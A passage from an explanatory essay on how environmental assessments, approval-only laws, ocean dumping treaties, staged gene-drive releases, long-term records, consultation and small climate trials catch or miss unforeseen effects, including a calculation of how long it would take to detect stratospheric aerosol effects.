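At the mines, assessors knew about the main pollutants but overestimated the measures for controlling them, which failed at 16 of the 25 mines. Assessments can also overstate benefits. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that three coal mines in British Columbia had delivered 59 percent of the jobs and 34 percent of the tax revenue forecast in their assessments. This matters because officials often approve a project on the grounds that its benefits outweigh its harms. The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Emissions blowouts rampant in Australia* reports that one in three Australian fossil fuel projects emits more than its owner estimated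 at approval. The foundation campaigns against such projects, but the error is in the same direction as in the other audits.

Forecasts sometimes err against developers. In 2009, researchers forecast that Egyptian vultures would go extinct in Spain, partly because of wind farms. *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?* reports that this has not happened, and that poisoning and deaths at wind farms have both declined. A warning can later look like a bad forecast because people acted on it, so audits may undervalue some of the most useful warnings.

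It is harder to find out whether impact statements change decisions. According to *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis*, few studies have tested whether projects would have turned out differently without an assessment of cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of a project and everything else affecting the same place. Assessors would have to look for many interactions in this kind of assessment, and *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of its old problems persist.

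American law has also narrowed what agencies must consider. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the agency approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to assess the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, describes 2025 as the most consequential year of cutbacks in the 55-year history of the National Environmental Policy Act. Faster approval has benefits, including for housing and public transport, but the ruling makes it easier for agencies to leave out effects that occur elsewhere or later.

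### Laws that forbid whatever nobody has approved

New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* prohibits importing or releasing any new organism without approval, rather than banning only the species known to be harmful. Similarly, in a design by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, a robot treats every change as forbidden until somebody allows it.

The applicant assesses the risks, Māori and the public submit comments, and an independent committee decides. Gerard and Barratt (2021), in *Risk assessment procedures for biological control agents in New Zealand*, explain that the committee must refuse an organism that is likely to significantly harm any indigenous species in its natural habitat, natural habitats themselves, or the country's genetic diversity. The rule therefore protects even a moth or a snail that nobody on the project values. The committee can also approve less than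 full release, such as field tests in containment or release under conditions (Environment Guide, *Types of Approval*).

The law has changed at least one decision. Growers wanted to use *Macrolophus pygmaeus*, a predatory bug with a broad diet, against greenhouse pests, and the committee declined the application. The refusal doesn't show that the bug would have done harm. A mistaken approval can become obvious, but nobody is likely to find out if this refusal was a mistake.

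The Act's overall results are hard to judge. New Zealand's surveys of weed agents have found no major harm to crops or native species, but many of those releases predate the Act. Biological control also became safer in countries without such a law, as testing improved. A review summarised in NZFFA's *Pests and Diseases of Forestry in New Zealand* found that scientists widely accept the Act and value its distance from political influence, but that the costs make biological control unaffordable for smaller growers. The government aims to make approvals more efficient and proportionate through its *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill*.

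Assessment also depends on people obeying the law. In 1997, a year before the Act's rules on organisms took effect, New Zealand officials refused to allow the import of a virus that kills rabbits. Farmers smuggled it in within about two months and spread it.

A law that bans every organism not specifically approved deals well with unlisted organisms but less well with unlisted effects. For example, a committee applying such a law in 1970 might well have approved Montana's gall flies.

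### The London treaties and ocean fertilisation

International rules on dumping at sea have made the same reversal. The London Convention of 1972 bans the dumping of listed materials and requires permits for others. The London Protocol of 1996, which is gradually replacing it, bans all dumping except for a short list of materials that countries may permit, such as dredged sediment.

Neither treaty clearly covered iron fertilisation. Both exclude material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, as long as this doesn't conflict with the treaty's aims, and a company could say that its iron had such a purpose. In 2008 the parties to both treaties agreed that they should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for assessing proposed experiments. An official first checks that the proposal is genuine science and that nobody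 stands to profit directly from the experiment. A fuller assessment then covers the site, the likely exposure of marine life, the possible effects and the monitoring plans.

Those decisions are not legally binding. A 2013 amendment to the Protocol would make the restrictions binding on countries that accept it. It would also let the parties regulate other kinds of marine geoengineering by adding them to an annex, which so far lists only ocean fertilisation. For geoengineering, the amendment therefore goes back to controlling only what is listed. It has not yet entered into force, because two thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it first and only about half a dozen of more than 50 had done so by 2025.

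In 2022 the parties chose four more techniques to examine: alkalinity enhancement, storing carbon in seaweed and other biomass, marine cloud brightening, and reflective materials such as microspheres. A year later they said that any use of these techniques beyond legitimate research should wait. For now, regulation depends mostly on national law. The United States has joined the Convention but not ratified the Protocol, and the LOC-NESS alkalinity trial went ahead under an American permit.

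There is little evidence that the framework finds harms. The last of the 13 iron trials, LOHAFEX, took place a year before the parties adopted the framework. Germany's research ministry delayed that trial in January 2009 while outside scientists reviewed the risks, then let it proceed. The rules may have discouraged commercial projects, but they didn't prevent the release off Haida Gwaii in 2012.

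### Staged release

In a staged release, people start small, take measurements, and expand only if the results meet conditions set beforehand. Plans for gene-drive mosquitoes are one example. A gene drive passes a genetic change to more than the usual share of offspring, so the change can spread through a wild population even if it slightly harms the insects that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives either to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes or to stop them from carrying the parasite. In 2024 the most advanced candidates were still in indoor cages.

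*Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* (Ogoyi, Njagi and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of monitoring that the European Union requires for genetically modified organisms. Case-specific monitoring checks for harms that the risk assessment identified. General surveillance looks for effects that the assessment did not anticipate, and researchers then investigate whether the organism caused them and whether they are harmful.

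Ogoyi and colleagues found that most jurisdictions don't require monitoring after the release of a biological control agent, and that voluntary monitoring usually measures whether the agent works. Brazil asked for broader monitoring when it approved mosquitoes engineered so that their offspring die young. The plan covered the insects and their genes at three sites, monthly for a year and then annually. It also covered a second mosquito species and environmental levels of the antibiotic tetracycline, which lets the offspring survive. These checks are sensible, but they cover only effects that somebody had already thought of.

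Monitoring changed a decision in a Japanese programme against the melon fly. Managers released sterile males to mate with wild females, but the females evolved to reject them. David and colleagues report that the managers changed the number of males they released and went on to eradicate the fly. A pest control programme has good reason to look for a loss of effectiveness, but harm to another insect might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

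A stage without any visible harm can also be less reassuring than it seems. If people check *n* independent sites and find no harm at any of them, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 30 clean sites, harm could still occur at 10 percent of sites, because there is a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing it at all 30. The calculation also assumes that the observers would recognise the harm if it were there.

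Monitoring can also end too early to catch an effect. Ogoyi and colleagues surveyed 46 African scientists, regulators and others, and half preferred to monitor for five years after a release. About 16 percent chose ten years, another 16 percent chose 20, and 13 percent wanted monitoring to last as long as the product stayed active. Researchers linked Montana's gall flies to hantavirus about 30 years after the release, so monitoring for five, ten or 20 years would have ended too soon.

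A rule for stopping an intervention is useful only if stopping limits its effects. Sterile insects leave no descendants, so their effects fade once releases end. Some gene drives would also die out or stay in one area, but a self-sustaining drive could keep spreading after the last release. The most important decision about such a drive therefore comes before the first mosquito release.

### Long records and stored samples

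Scientists have discovered some unlisted effects through measurements they started for other reasons. British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley, in Antarctica, in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. By the 1980s chemists expected CFCs to thin the layer gradually, but nobody had predicted a deep hole over Antarctica every spring. The Halley record revealed the hole in 1985. A NASA satellite had measured the same low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

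In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe examined eggshells from private collections and found that peregrine falcons' shells had become nearly a fifth lighter for their size since about 1947, soon after farmers began using the insecticide DDT. The old eggshells, like the stored samples from the iron trials that turned out to contain domoic acid, made it possible to test an idea that nobody had thought of when they were collected.

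Neither discovery came very early, and both depended on somebody asking the right question. But a long record gives later researchers a baseline they can't create after the fact. For an ocean or climate project, archiving water, sediment and tissue samples before and during the work would be fairly cheap, and nobody would need to know in advance what to test for.

### Asking the people affected

Ogoyi and colleagues also asked an open question. Their survey asked people to rate a list of possible harms from gene-drive mosquitoes. The researchers then invited 24 of the participants to a workshop in Nairobi and asked them to name concerns without a list, under four broad headings: human health, animal health, biodiversity and water quality.

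The participants raised 32 concerns, some of them overlapping. Several were unusual. If mosquitoes changed their feeding times, people might have to change when they went outdoors. Eliminating the malaria parasite might weaken people's immunity. Some inspectors might lose the living insect larvae they use as a sign of clean water. This suggests that even experts who have already seen a list can add to it when someone asks them an open question. But the mosquitoes were hypothetical, so nobody knows whether any of the 32 would really happen. Villagers living with the mosquitoes might also have raised different concerns from these participants, who were researchers, environmental experts and regulators.

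Whale counts in Alaska are stronger evidence that affected people can supply missing facts. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission banned Iñupiat hunters from taking bowhead whales, after scientists estimated that only 600 to 2,000 remained. The scientists had counted whales passing in open water near the edge of the ice. The hunters said that many whales travelled further out or beneath the ice. Researchers later added underwater microphones and aerial surveys, which supported the hunters' account, and by the late 1980s the estimate was above 7,000. The commission allowed limited hunting again and later raised the quota.

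Objections to a lack of consultation also stopped SCoPEx, a solar geoengineering experiment at Harvard University. The team planned to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami organisations, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for its cancellation. They objected that nobody had consulted them, and argued that the research could weaken efforts to cut emissions and lead towards a technology with catastrophic risks. The project's own advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard ended the project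 in 2024 without flying the balloon.

The objectors brought concerns about geoengineering into a decision that might otherwise have covered only the safety of a balloon. Robock had listed several of these concerns in 2008. The objectors didn't identify a physical danger from the flight, which posed hardly any. The cancellation meant losing the later flights, which could have improved scientists' understanding of how particles grow and react in the stratosphere.

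Similar disputes are likely to return. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### Why small climate trials can't reveal climate effects

A balloon flight can test how particles behave but can't show whether SAI would reduce rainfall in India. To see a change in the climate, scientists have to distinguish it from natural variability. Suppose a quantity varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and SAI changes its average by Δ. Scientists compare the *n* years before SAI with the *n* years after. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). If they want the change to be at least twice that, they need

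*n* = 8 × (σ/Δ)².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the wait. Global temperature varies by roughly 0.1°C from year to year, which gives these figures:

| Cooling | Years needed before and after |
|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 1 |
| 0.1°C | 8 |
| 0.05°C | 32 |
| 0.02°C | 200 |

Changes in regional rainfall are much harder to detect. If rainfall varies by 15 percent from year to year and SAI reduces it by 5 percent, scientists would need 72 years of data from before SAI begins and another 72 from after. Even then, they would miss a real 5 percent reduction about half the time. The formula also assumes that nothing else is changing the climate.

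Better statistical methods can shorten the wait by combining many measurements. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, the November 2026 study of how soon a classifier could tell five strategies apart, compares its results with earlier work. In simulations, after about the first five years, a classifier using only land temperatures could tell perfectly whether SAI was under way. Another could identify within about two years which of seven latitudes a single operator was using. Telling the five coordinated strategies apart took eight to 14 years.

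Those simulations began in 2035 and gradually lowered warming from about 1.5°C to 1°C over ten years. A real programme of that size would need several million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, perhaps a quarter of what Pinatubo released, so it would already be a deployment by the time anyone could identify its effects. The effects of a smaller programme would be harder to identify. In simulations that held warming at 1.5°C, which need less cooling, the classifier never assigned the correct strategy an average probability above 41 percent. With a target of 0.5°C, that probability reached 70 to 91 percent, depending on which measurements the classifier used.

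Local evidence was weak too. The best classifier combined all the global and regional measurements and reached 87 percent accuracy in its best year. No classifier using a single variable in a single region did better than 60 percent. A government that monitored only its own rainfall would learn little about which strategy caused a change.

These times come from one climate model with only three simulations of each strategy, so the real ones could be shorter or longer. The task was also easier than looking for an unlisted effect, because the classifier learned from examples of all five strategies and only had to choose among them. There are no examples to learn from when nobody has imagined the effect.

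Operators could make effects easier to detect by increasing and reducing injections on a known schedule, then looking for changes that follow the same schedule. This might work for effects that appear within months, such as changes in sunlight, but it would do little to reveal slow ones, such as changes in the deep ocean or in forests. Small trials are still useful for studying particles, chemistry and equipment, where scientists can measure the result directly. The only real test for effects on the climate is a programme that grows slowly and stays small enough to end safely.

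### Practices and the omissions they address

An effect can be missing from a list because nobody valued it, nobody tested for it, it arose through interactions, it fell outside the area or period assessed, or it came from people's responses to the project.

| Practice | Evidence | Reasons for omission it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements | Audits of ordinary projects found few missed impacts but many poor or vague forecasts | Nobody tested for it, if the effect is a familiar one |
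| Checks after construction | Found bat deaths at half of the wind farms where assessors expected no significant harm or saw no need for a survey | Nobody tested for it; interactions |
| Approval-only laws | New Zealand refused a predatory bug; the law's overall effect is unclear | Nobody valued it |
| London treaties' framework | Little use so far; an earlier review delayed one trial without stopping it | Outside the area assessed |
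| Staged release with monitoring | Helped managers rescue the melon fly programme; weak evidence on unlisted harms | Interactions, if they appear quickly |
| Long records and stored samples | Revealed the ozone hole, thin eggshells and domoic acid, often late | Nobody tested for it; outside the period assessed |
| Consultation | Corrected a whale count and stopped the SCoPEx flight | Nobody valued it; people's responses |
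| Small climate trials | Can measure particles and chemistry, but not effects on the climate | Nobody tested for it, for local effects only |
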